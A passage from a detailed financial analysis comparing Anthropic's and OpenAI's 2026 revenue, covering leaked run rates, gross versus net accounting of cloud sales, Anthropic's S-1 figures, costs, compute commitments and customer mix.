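Mistakes spread in the same way. Quartz wrote that Anthropic had brought in about $10 billion "during all of 2025," and the digest that cited CNBC gave the same amount as annual revenue. The S-1 later showed that 2025 revenue was under $4.6 billion. The most likely explanation is that someone mistook the year-end run rate of about $9 billion for a year's revenue, and others copied it.

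You and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, were more careful with the same material in *An update on AI's most important number*. In August they put the two companies' combined run rate at $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, but warned that the dates and amounts behind these reports are too uncertain to take such calculations literally. That also applies to the interpolations above, so the crossing could easily have come a week or two before or after 23 March, and OpenAI's figure for May could be off by a few billion dollars.

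#### Who leaks, and when

Many of these figures came out when they could help someone sell shares. The $25 billion figure leaked about four weeks before OpenAI announced its funding round on 31 March. The two August figures appeared while both companies were preparing to go public.

There may be no OpenAI figure for May because people who want to sell shares choose good months to talk about. If the spring had gone well, someone would probably have told a reporter. The gap in OpenAI's series, from the end of March to August, covers its weakest stretch before the autumn, when the run rate rose by perhaps 20% in three months.

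Some leaks were unflattering to OpenAI. On 18 August, five days after Bloomberg's report, the Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18% from the first quarter to the second. The Journal's December report came while OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to the Financial Times, and can't have made raising the money easier. The sources for those stories presumably had different motives from the sources for the $40 billion figure, yet all of the figures put OpenAI well behind Anthropic. If OpenAI's supporters had known of a run rate anywhere near $47 billion in May, they would have had a strong reason to leak it.

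## How each company counts sales made through cloud providers

OpenAI argued in April that Anthropic's run rate was about $8 billion too high because of how Anthropic counts sales made through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reports those sales gross, including the cloud provider's share, while OpenAI reports at least some of its own net, excluding that share. Part of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from this difference in accounting. How much depends on the share of each sale the cloud provider keeps, which differs greatly between Anthropic and OpenAI.

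### A $100 sale in both sets of books

Suppose a bank buys $100 worth of Claude through its Amazon account. Amazon bills the bank and keeps, say, $15. Anthropic records $100 of revenue. It lists the provider's cut under sales and marketing costs, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026).

Now suppose the bank buys $100 worth of OpenAI's models through Microsoft. OpenAI keeps about 20% of a cloud sale, according to the people who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*. OpenAI therefore records $20 in revenue, and the other $80 doesn't appear in its accounts as either revenue or a cost.

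| | Customer pays | Cloud provider keeps | Revenue on a gross basis | Revenue on a net basis | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | $15 (assumed) | $100 | $85 | $100 |
| OpenAI | $100 | $80 | $100 | $20 | $20 |

The bank spends the same amount in both cases, but Anthropic reports five times as much revenue as OpenAI. OpenAI's reporting method affects this gap more than Anthropic's does. OpenAI would report $80 more if it switched to gross reporting, whereas Anthropic would report only $15 less if it switched to net.

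The choice does not affect profit. If running Claude for the bank cost Anthropic $60, it would have $25 left under either method. That is 25% of gross revenue or 29% of net revenue, so gross reporting makes a company look larger but less profitable per dollar of sales.

Even on a net basis, Anthropic's $85 and OpenAI's $20 aren't fully comparable. Anthropic has to pay for computing out of its $85. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers and sells them as part of its cloud service, so Microsoft presumably pays for most of the computing out of its $80, and OpenAI's $20 is closer to a royalty.

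In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) notes from the prospectus that the cloud providers also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. Those sales involve no resale, so there is no reseller's cut to dispute.

Zinner also writes that Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic and, when they fall due, can choose to recover money by paying Anthropic less under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements include the resale of Claude, Anthropic could record revenue from a sale and have its debt reduced instead of receiving cash.

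### Principal or agent

Under American accounting rules, whether a company records revenue gross or net depends on whether it controls the service before the customer gets it. A company that does is the "principal" and records the full price, while one that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an "agent" and records its fee or commission. Signs of control include being mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, bearing the risk of unsold stock and being free to set the price.

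Amazon's online shop uses both methods. It records the full price as revenue when it sells a kettle from its own stock, but only its fees when another merchant sells one through the site.

A model sale through a cloud provider is hard to classify because the AI company built the model, but the cloud provider may hold the customer's contract and account and send the bill. Patience writes that Anthropic regards itself as the primary provider and the clouds as distribution channels, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the primary provider of the models that Microsoft sells.

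Both positions are reasonable. Anthropic pays to run Claude on Amazon's servers, which suggests it delivers the service itself and uses Amazon as a storefront. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, which likewise supports OpenAI's accounting. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that even two companies "with the same business model" could reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they made to the SEC.

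Anthropic still counted sales through cloud marketplaces gross in the S-1 it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The filing includes audited accounts for 2025, so Anthropic's auditor has presumably accepted the method. SEC staff had the confidential draft from June, which gave them almost five months to object before the public version came out.

Anthropic's correspondence with the SEC should show what the staff asked about counting these sales and how the company answered. Axios expected the letters to include Anthropic's justification. The SEC normally publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic was still amending its filing on 10 November, so the letters weren't due before about 10 December.

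### Two claims of $8 billion

The Information reported in March that Anthropic and OpenAI counted cloud sales differently. The difference became important once Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate on 6 April.

On 10 April, Albergotti reported, citing a person familiar with the numbers, that counting cloud sales gross would increase OpenAI's run rate by up to $8 billion. That would raise it from $24 billion to as much as $32 billion, slightly above Anthropic's. Albergotti concluded that Anthropic probably hadn't overtaken OpenAI yet, and warned that leaked figures "hardly ever match up" with what companies report once they go public.

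Two days later OpenAI's new revenue chief, Denise Dresser, sent staff a strategy memo, which The Verge obtained. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* reported that Dresser called Anthropic's run rate "inflated" and that Anthropic had no immediate comment. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo* reported that OpenAI believed Anthropic had overstated its run rate by about $8 billion, largely by "grossing up" its revenue-sharing deals with Google and Amazon. Without that $8 billion, Anthropic would have been at $22 billion, behind OpenAI's $24 billion.

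Albergotti's source added $8 billion to OpenAI's run rate, while Dresser subtracted $8 billion from Anthropic's. The two claims are easy to confuse because each puts OpenAI ahead by about $2 billion. Applying both adjustments would count the accounting difference twice and put OpenAI ahead by $32 billion to $22 billion.

The two amounts match, which is odd because one depends on OpenAI's contracts and the other on Anthropic's. Perhaps both came from a single estimate that someone attributed to the wrong company, but this is only a guess.

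Albergotti's version is plausible. If OpenAI records 20 cents of each dollar of cloud sales, the missing $8 billion would be the other 80 cents on $10 billion of sales. OpenAI would already be recording the remaining $2 billion, or about 8% of its run rate, which is a small share for a company that got more than 40% of its revenue from businesses.

Dresser also wrote that OpenAI's net reporting of its Microsoft revenue was closer to the "standards we would be held to as a public company," according to The Decoder. This criticism of Anthropic is weaker now that Anthropic has filed a prospectus that uses gross reporting.

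Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that the memo was an admission that OpenAI had "an Anthropic problem" in selling to large firms, "dressed up as competitive intelligence." He also said that neither company was reporting annual recurring revenue on a basis that would survive an audit by one of the big accounting firms. Nobody has audited either company's run rate, so his claim is untested, but the S-1 suggests that an auditor would not reject gross reporting of cloud sales.

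### How much the clouds keep of Anthropic's sales

In early September a source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net reporting would lower the company's revenue by only 6% to 10%. This is the closest thing to a rebuttal of Dresser's figure, although Axios didn't say whether the source was speaking for Anthropic. On a run rate of $30 billion, the reduction would be $1.8 billion to $3 billion.

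The two estimates imply that cloud providers keep very different shares of the sales made through them. If those sales are nearly half of Anthropic's total, a 6% to 10% reduction means the providers keep roughly 12% to 20% of each of those sales. Dresser's $8 billion is 27% of $30 billion, so the providers would have to keep more than half.

Figures from before the dispute support the lower estimate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* summarized The Information's February analysis of Anthropic's forecasts and past payments. Anthropic had paid cloud providers about $1.3 million in 2024 as their share of sales. It expected to pay about $360 million for 2025, $1.9 billion for 2026 and $6.4 billion for 2027, or roughly a tenth of its revenue.

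The S-1 lists Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so $360 million would be about 8% of it. That is in the middle of the range that Axios's source gave seven months later. The dollar forecast for 2026 is out of date because Anthropic's sales have grown much faster than it expected, but the percentage is still useful.

Amazon has received roughly half of the gross profit on Claude sales made through its cloud, according to reporting relayed by PYMNTS. Gross profit here means what is left after Anthropic pays Amazon to run the model. If a $100 sale costs $60 to run, for example, the gross profit is $40 and Amazon gets $20 of it.

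Under that arrangement, Amazon's cut is at most half of the sale, and only if running Claude costs nothing. Patience puts Anthropic's gross margin at roughly 50%, which would give Amazon about 25% of each sale. That is somewhat above the 12% to 20% implied by Axios's source, but Google and Microsoft may take less, and margins may be lower on cloud sales than on direct ones. Dresser's estimate would require an average cut of more than half across all three providers, which is very hard to reconcile with these terms.

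Dresser may have deducted the cost of running Claude as well as the providers' cut, to make Anthropic's cloud sales comparable with OpenAI's royalty from Microsoft. With $15 billion of cloud sales, a 50% gross margin and Amazon's terms at every provider, Anthropic would keep $3.75 billion, and the deduction would be a little over $11 billion. If cloud sales were a smaller share of revenue, the deduction would fall to $8 billion. This would be a defensible way to compare what the two companies keep, but it isn't net reporting, because companies don't subtract their computing costs from revenue. Alternatively, OpenAI may have guessed wrong about contracts it hadn't seen.

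### OpenAI's "$70 billion"

On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that OpenAI's run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Other outlets repeated the number. The latest widely reported figure for Anthropic was $65 billion, reached in July, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had retaken the lead.

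Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the run rate to $50 billion. The $70 billion came from information given to investors, who had wanted an OpenAI figure calculated by Anthropic's method. Dresser, of OpenAI, had accused Anthropic in April of using accounting that made its revenue look bigger than it was, and by September OpenAI's investors had a figure for OpenAI that used the same accounting.

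Gross reporting would add $20 billion, or 40%, to OpenAI's run rate, whereas net reporting would lower Anthropic's by at most about 10%. If OpenAI still kept 20% of its sales through cloud providers, the extra $20 billion would imply about $25 billion of such sales, two and a half times the $10 billion implied in April. OpenAI's total run rate roughly doubled over the same period.

Faster growth in cloud sales is believable because Mills reported that OpenAI's revenue from businesses had more than doubled since the start of July. OpenAI had also begun selling through Amazon, where Dresser's memo described demand as "frankly staggering." OpenAI may not receive the same 20 cents under its Amazon contract, so the $25 billion is only a rough figure.

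The original story also helps compare the two companies in May. If OpenAI's run rate rose by more than 70% to almost $70 billion, it was at most about $41 billion at the start of July. This assumes that the $70 billion and the growth rate were both gross figures. They almost certainly were, because the $6.7 billion that OpenAI booked in the second quarter is too low for a net run rate of $41 billion at the start of July.

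### The comparison on a common basis

Gross reporting better shows how much customers spend on each company's models, while net reporting better shows how much money each company has available to spend, although OpenAI has fewer costs to pay out of its royalty. The table shows the run rates both ways, using the 6% to 10% reduction for Anthropic.

| Date | As reported: Anthropic / OpenAI | Both net: Anthropic / OpenAI | Both gross: Anthropic / OpenAI |
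|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | $30bn / $24bn | $27–28bn / $24bn | $30bn / up to $32bn |
| Mid-May | $47bn / about $27bn (interpolated) | $42–44bn / about $27bn | $47bn / about $35–38bn |
| End of September | $71bn / $50bn | $64–67bn / $50bn | $71bn / almost $70bn |
| End of November | $81bn (31 October) / $50bn | $73–76bn / $50bn | $81bn / about $70bn |

OpenAI's gross figure for April includes the full $8 billion from Albergotti's source. One end of the May range comes from adding the same $8 billion, and the other from scaling up by September's ratio of 70 to 50. The November figure also uses that ratio.

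Which company led in April depends on the accounting method. Anthropic was ahead by $3 billion or $4 billion on a net basis, while OpenAI may have been ahead by up to $2 billion on a gross basis. Using Dresser's reduction instead of the one from Axios's source would also put OpenAI ahead on a net basis, but hers is the weaker estimate. The headlines on 6 April about Anthropic overtaking OpenAI were therefore premature if they are taken to mean that customers were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. But at the growth rates implied by the table, Anthropic would have passed even the highest gross figure for OpenAI by around 20 April.

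In May Anthropic was ahead by about $15 billion to $17 billion net and $9 billion to $12 billion gross. It would still be ahead on a net basis using Dresser's larger reduction instead of the low one. Dresser's $8 billion was 27% of Anthropic's April run rate, and taking 27% off $47 billion leaves about $34 billion, well above OpenAI's $27 billion.

On a gross basis, Anthropic led OpenAI by at least $6 billion in May. OpenAI's gross run rate was no higher than $41 billion at the start of July, and its sales were rising, so it can't have been higher than that in May. The smallest lead the estimates give is $2 billion, which comes from scaling up the highest estimate of OpenAI's May run rate, $32 billion, by September's ratio. The result, about $45 billion, is too high because it exceeds the $41 billion limit.

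OpenAI is ahead in May only if the two companies' sales are counted by different methods. Dresser's reduction would leave Anthropic at $34 billion, and gross reporting could raise OpenAI to $38 billion, but making both adjustments repeats April's double counting.

The accounting method has a larger effect on the gap later in the year. In August the figures were $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Axios correctly pointed out in September that net reporting would still leave Anthropic $19 billion to $21 billion ahead, so accounting couldn't explain the whole difference. But that comparison understates the effect of accounting. If OpenAI's figure is instead scaled up to gross by September's ratio, it becomes $56 billion, and Anthropic's lead shrinks from $25 billion to $9 billion.

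By the end of September, OpenAI had almost caught up with Anthropic on a gross basis, which counts everything customers spend. Anthropic was still at least $14 billion ahead on a net basis, because much of what OpenAI's customers spent went to its cloud partners. OpenAI's run rate then stopped growing, and by the end of November Anthropic's gross lead was back to around $11 billion.

Booked revenue, which doesn't depend on either company's run-rate formula, also suggests that Anthropic was ahead in May. Anthropic booked $11.555 billion in the second quarter, according to Rijo, compared with OpenAI's reported $6.7 billion. Net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure to between $10.4 billion and $10.9 billion, and September's ratio would raise OpenAI's to about $9.4 billion, but Anthropic would still be ahead with either adjustment.

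OpenAI, however, was ahead in the first quarter, even with its cloud sales counted net and Anthropic's counted gross, the combination that favors Anthropic most. Anthropic booked $4.731 billion, and OpenAI's reported growth of 18% between the two quarters implies that it booked about $5.7 billion.

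## What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic's S-1 gives no run rate for May, so readers can check the $47 billion figure only against the revenue the company booked around that time. The first public version, from 26 October, covered six quarters up to June 2026. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter, and another on 10 November filled in the October run rate. Anthropic planned to list its shares on Nasdaq later that month.

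An auditor has given an opinion on only some of these figures.

| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.585 billion | Audited |
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.731 billion | Unaudited |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.555 billion | Unaudited |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.956 billion | Unaudited |
| Adjusted operating income, third quarter | $2.463 billion | Unaudited, and Anthropic's own measure |
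| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | about $81 billion | Internal data with no outside check |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a note in which Anthropic describes its interim statements as unaudited. This applies to the second quarter, which includes May. An auditor will probably first cover that quarter in the full-year 2026 accounts, which should come out in early 2027. Investors could sue over a false figure whether or not it was audited.

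### Testing the $47 billion

Anthropic booked $16.286 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, including $4.731 billion in the first quarter, so second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion. Four quarters at that level would total $46.2 billion.

If sales rose evenly from April to June, Anthropic was selling at a rate of about $46 billion a year on 16 May, the midpoint of the second quarter. This estimate uses only booked revenue and is very close to the $47 billion Anthropic announced.

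The test also works in the other direction. Anthropic's run rate was $30 billion on 6 April, $47 billion at some point in May and, according to the leaked investor update, $65 billion at the end of July. Suppose it reached $47 billion on 15 May and rose in a straight line between each pair of dates. Dividing each month's average run rate by twelve gives the sales for that month:

- April: $34 billion ÷ 12 = $2.8 billion
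- May: $47 billion ÷ 12 = $3.9 billion
- June: $54 billion ÷ 12 = $4.5 billion

The total is just over $11.2 billion, within 3% of what Anthropic booked.

This calculation slightly favours Anthropic, because a 28-day run rate reflects sales from about two weeks earlier. Moving all three run rates back by two weeks raises the total to $12.4 billion, 7% more than the company booked. If Anthropic passed $47 billion only on 27 May, the day before the announcement, the total is $11.9 billion, which is 3% too high. The gap may mean that Anthropic reached $47 billion fairly late in the month, that growth was less even than the straight lines assume, or that the run rate slightly overstated revenue. Even if the run rate was overstated by the full 7%, the correct figure for May would have been about $44 billion.

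The same method, with the two-week shift, can be applied to all three quarters:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue implied by run rates | Revenue in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.9 billion | $4.73 billion |
| Second | $11.9–12.4 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $16.96 billion |

The first-quarter result largely answers the objection from Zitron, who got $5.25 billion by adding up run rates without allowing for the lag. The close match in the third quarter is weaker evidence because it depends on a September run rate that Ehsan calculated and Anthropic never published.

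A large error in the May figure would be hard to reconcile with these accounts. Suppose Anthropic was selling at $35 billion a year in mid-May, about 25% less than it announced. To book $11.555 billion for the quarter, it would have had to raise its run rate to about $80 billion by the end of June. Sales would then have had to fall sharply, because they averaged only $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Nothing in the leaks or the filing suggests that happened.

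Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were violating its usage policies, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the same share applied in May, these customers accounted for $2.4 billion to $3.3 billion of the run rate. Without them, the run rate would be about $44 billion, still far more than OpenAI's estimated $27 billion.

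### How the forecasts and press figures compare

In May, Anthropic told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and adjusted operating profit of $559 million. Revenue was 6% higher than forecast, and adjusted operating profit was about $2.2 billion, roughly four times the forecast. Even without the adjustments, operating profit was $974 million.

The forecast was therefore cautious, at least on profit. A company about to sell shares has good reason to set a target it can beat, so this is little evidence of how well Anthropic can predict its own business. But the revenue forecast supports the run rate. It implied annualized sales averaging $43.6 billion over the quarter, which is plausible for a company whose run rate was around $30 billion at the start of April and passed $47 billion in May.

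The S-1 also confirmed leaked figures for Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported in August what Anthropic told investors about the quarter.

The third-quarter leak was less accurate on profit than on revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The first public S-1 only included results through June, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a poor quarter. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short a time to prepare accounts for a prospectus. Anthropic added the quarter a week later, before the planned share sale, with revenue of $16.956 billion and a margin of 15%, both better than the leaked figures.

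Press figures for 2025 were much further off:

- The Information's $4.5 billion was about 2% too low.
- The $7 billion that Roytburg repeated was 53% too high.
- The $10 billion in Quartz was more than double the audited $4.585 billion.

The $7 billion figure, like the $10 billion one, was probably a run rate mistaken for a year's revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from $5 billion in August to $9 billion in December and would have passed $7 billion sometime in the autumn.

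This mistake matters so much for Anthropic because its revenue grew quickly during 2025. The company's filing shows revenue of $1.16 billion in the first half and $1.382 billion in the third quarter, which leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth, or nearly 45% of the year's total. A run rate taken in December was therefore bound to be far higher than revenue for the whole year.

### OpenAI's quarterly revenue

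OpenAI has not published a prospectus and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), has put off any listing until 2027. The comparison is therefore between Anthropic's filed accounts and what OpenAI has told investors and reporters.

The third-quarter figure has the best source. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, gave it publicly on 10 November, after an unnamed person had first disclosed it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). The second-quarter figure was leaked. The first-quarter figure of about $5.7 billion is inferred from OpenAI's reported growth, but it fits the $2 billion a month that the company announced in March.

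The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about 2.6 times what it had been a year earlier (*OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*, 2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | about $3.8 billion | Implied by the growth rate |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | about $5.7 billion | Implied by the growth rate |
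| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | about $6.7 billion | Leak to The Wall Street Journal |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion | Friar |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, going from about $1 billion behind in the first quarter to nearly $5 billion ahead. Its lead grew to about $7 billion in the third quarter but barely changed in percentage terms. Anthropic booked roughly 70% more than OpenAI in both the second and third quarters.

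Quarterly totals also give a rough date for when Anthropic's sales overtook OpenAI's. From the first quarter to the second, Anthropic's revenue grew by a factor of 2.44 and OpenAI's by a factor of 1.18. If both companies grew at steady percentage rates, their daily sales were equal around 9 March. A 28-day run rate would have shown this about two weeks later, which matches the 23 March estimate based on the companies' run rates.

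The companies count cloud sales differently, and counting both companies' sales gross moves that date into April. Anthropic would still lead in the third quarter if its revenue were counted net and OpenAI's gross. Net reporting would lower Anthropic's revenue to between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion, while scaling OpenAI's up by September's ratio of gross to net gives about $14 billion.

OpenAI's second-quarter figure would have to be about 40% too low for the company to have matched Anthropic. OpenAI was trying to raise money and had no reason to let investors believe an understated figure. Its figures could still be wrong, since nobody outside the company can check them. October's correction of its run rate from almost $70 billion to $50 billion shows how easily a leaked number can be repeated without a clear account of what it measures.

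### What the revenue cost

The S-1 was the first public document to give Anthropic's costs in detail. Companies can increase revenue by selling at a loss, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI would mean less if it had done so.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
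| Adjusted operating profit or loss | about −$0.6 billion | about +$2.2 billion | +$2.46 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025. Excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable gifts, it had an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue.

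Investors have reason to be wary of the adjusted figures because they leave out stock-based pay. This is common among technology companies, but employees accept shares in place of salary, and issuing them reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. Excluding the charitable charges is easier to justify. These charges, for a program that matches employees' donations, were $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

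The other large cost that quarter was $5.0 billion of computing capacity on short-term contracts. Anthropic wrote that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than what it buys under multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The return to an operating loss gives some support to Zitron's argument that SpaceX's discount had made the second quarter look better than it was. But the adjusted margin fell only from 19% to 15%, so most of the improvement since the first quarter lasted.

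Anthropic's sales grew much faster than its computing costs. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Over that period, revenue rose from about $2.0 billion to $11.6 billion, while computing costs rose from roughly $3 billion to $5.6 billion. If Anthropic had grown by selling far below cost, its computing costs should have risen at least as fast as its sales.

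OpenAI's reported losses are much larger. 凤凰网, citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's adjusted operating margin at −150% in the second quarter and −109% in the third. On third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, that is a loss of about $10.9 billion, the figure in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The two companies may exclude different costs from their adjusted results, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than $13 billion in one quarter.

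#### Cash flow

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period of 2025. A company can take in cash while reporting an operating loss because some of its costs, such as stock-based pay, aren't paid in cash.

Capital spending took $482 million of that cash, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Tully was surprised that capital spending was so low. Anthropic had mostly rented its computing capacity, so its suppliers paid for the chips and buildings. It now plans to buy some of the chips itself, and those purchases will reduce free cash flow.

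Commentators disagreed about whether to call the company profitable. Mowshowitz did, citing its cash flow and the $131 billion it still had on hand after raising $141 billion. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), described profit as "still elusive." By ordinary accounting rules, Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the three quarters. Its cash position shows that it wasn't using up investors' money to sustain sales, but in the S-1 it told investors to expect further losses.

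#### The $80.7 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. Nolan calls it one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. About $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can take repayment in shares. If those shares are later worth $300, a company that records the loan at its current value owes $300 on paper and has to book a $200 loss. The company hasn't paid anyone anything, and the loss comes only from the rise in its shares' value.

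The charge was so large because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. It doesn't mean that Claude was losing money. Another $21.9 billion of similar charges made up most of the third quarter's $23.3 billion net loss. Mowshowitz wrote that investors had in effect already converted the notes, in which case Anthropic will settle them in shares rather than cash.

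The operating loss explains less than 1% of the half-year total. Other non-operating items account for the remaining $7.7 billion or so.

#### The compute commitments

Anthropic has also promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing capacity, with published totals ranging from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026) reports that the $518 billion figure came from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw. Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026) notes that the public filing of 26 October left the total blank, so readers had to add up the contracts. The amendments then supplied official totals, which EconoTimes covered in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate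 Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Confidential draft, via Reuters | Infrastructure over a decade |
| $630 billion | Tully, from the October filing | Seven listed contracts |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz, from the October filing | Compute commitments |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, up to 2045 |
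| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

Most of the difference comes from what each total includes. The official totals span about two decades and include leases that haven't started and deals signed after September. Anthropic was also still adding commitments, and the amount it had promised Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first filing and the first amendment.

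Some of this money may never be spent. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in arrangements that have termination rights or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. The other $682 billion or so is harder to get out of. Tully estimates that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion, or 70% of the value of the seven contracts. This figure is lower mostly because it excludes commitments outside those contracts. The amount Tully counts as cancellable, $189 billion, is similar to Anthropic's $213.8 billion.

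The official totals also leave out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under computing deals with no fixed dollar amount. Including this spending would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

The payments due soon matter more than the total. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, just over four times its third-quarter revenue. From then until the end of 2030, its commitments average about $117 billion a year, nearly 50% more than its October run rate.

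Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity, while most of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue, less than a sixth of what it must pay for computing in the year from October.

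## Who buys Claude and what drove the growth

Anthropic owes its computing suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year whether or not its customers keep buying, so it matters who those customers are and why their spending rose so fast. In May the company attributed the growth to wider adoption among large firms, and its finance chief singled out Claude Code and Cowork. Business customers clearly supplied most of the revenue. There is good evidence that Claude Code contributed to the growth, though it stops in February, and there is almost none for Cowork.

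### What Anthropic disclosed about its products

Claude Code became generally available in May 2025. By 12 February 2026 its run rate had passed $2.5 billion, which Anthropic said was more than double its level at the start of the year. Over the same six weeks, weekly users doubled and business subscriptions quadrupled. Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, put its run rate at $1.25 billion at the end of 2025. On Asplund's figures, it was the largest AI coding product by February, ahead of Cursor at $2 billion and OpenAI's Codex, which had been at $1 billion in January.

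Claude Code therefore added about $1.25 billion, or a quarter, of the $5 billion rise in Anthropic's total run rate. There are no product figures after that. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* noted in September that Anthropic's newsroom had published no revenue figures of any kind since 1 June. An analyst told Morningstar that Claude Code was the "biggest catalyst" for growth, but the figure given in support was still the one from February.

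| Period | Growth in total run rate | Part with a published product figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to 12 February 2026 | about $5 billion | about $1.25 billion, from Claude Code |
| 12 February to May 2026 | about $33 billion | none |

About 3% of the $38 billion that Anthropic added to its revenue run rate between the end of 2025 and May 2026 can be traced to a named product through published figures. PitchBook (2026) listed the breakdown of revenue among the things investors needed to know before they could justify Anthropic's valuation.

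One can guess at Claude Code's run rate in May. It was about $8 billion if Claude Code kept its February share of the total, 18%, or about $11 billion if it kept doubling every six weeks. Claude Code would then account for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the $38 billion. Coding as a whole must account for more, because many programmers use Claude inside other companies' tools, and what those companies pay for tokens isn't Claude Code revenue.

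The customer counts are an even poorer measure of revenue. The number of customers spending over $1 million a year doubled to more than 1,000 between February and early April, according to Anthropic (2026). Five hundred extra customers at the minimum of $1 million each come to $0.5 billion, but the run rate rose by $16 billion between the two dates. Their contribution was surely much larger, since some of these firms spend far more than the minimum, but a count of customers above a threshold can't show how much larger.

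The S-1 gives a more useful breakdown of customers. According to Sacra, about 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26% came from roughly 40 million smaller customers. Anthropic was right to credit organizations with big budgets for its growth. But the word "adoption" suggests new customers signing up, and much of the growth seems to have come from existing customers spending more.

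Anthropic launched Cowork in January with eleven plug-ins for fields such as sales, law and finance. It has not published Cowork's revenue and may never report it separately, because in September it began merging Cowork and ordinary chat into one product.

### What one bug fix costs

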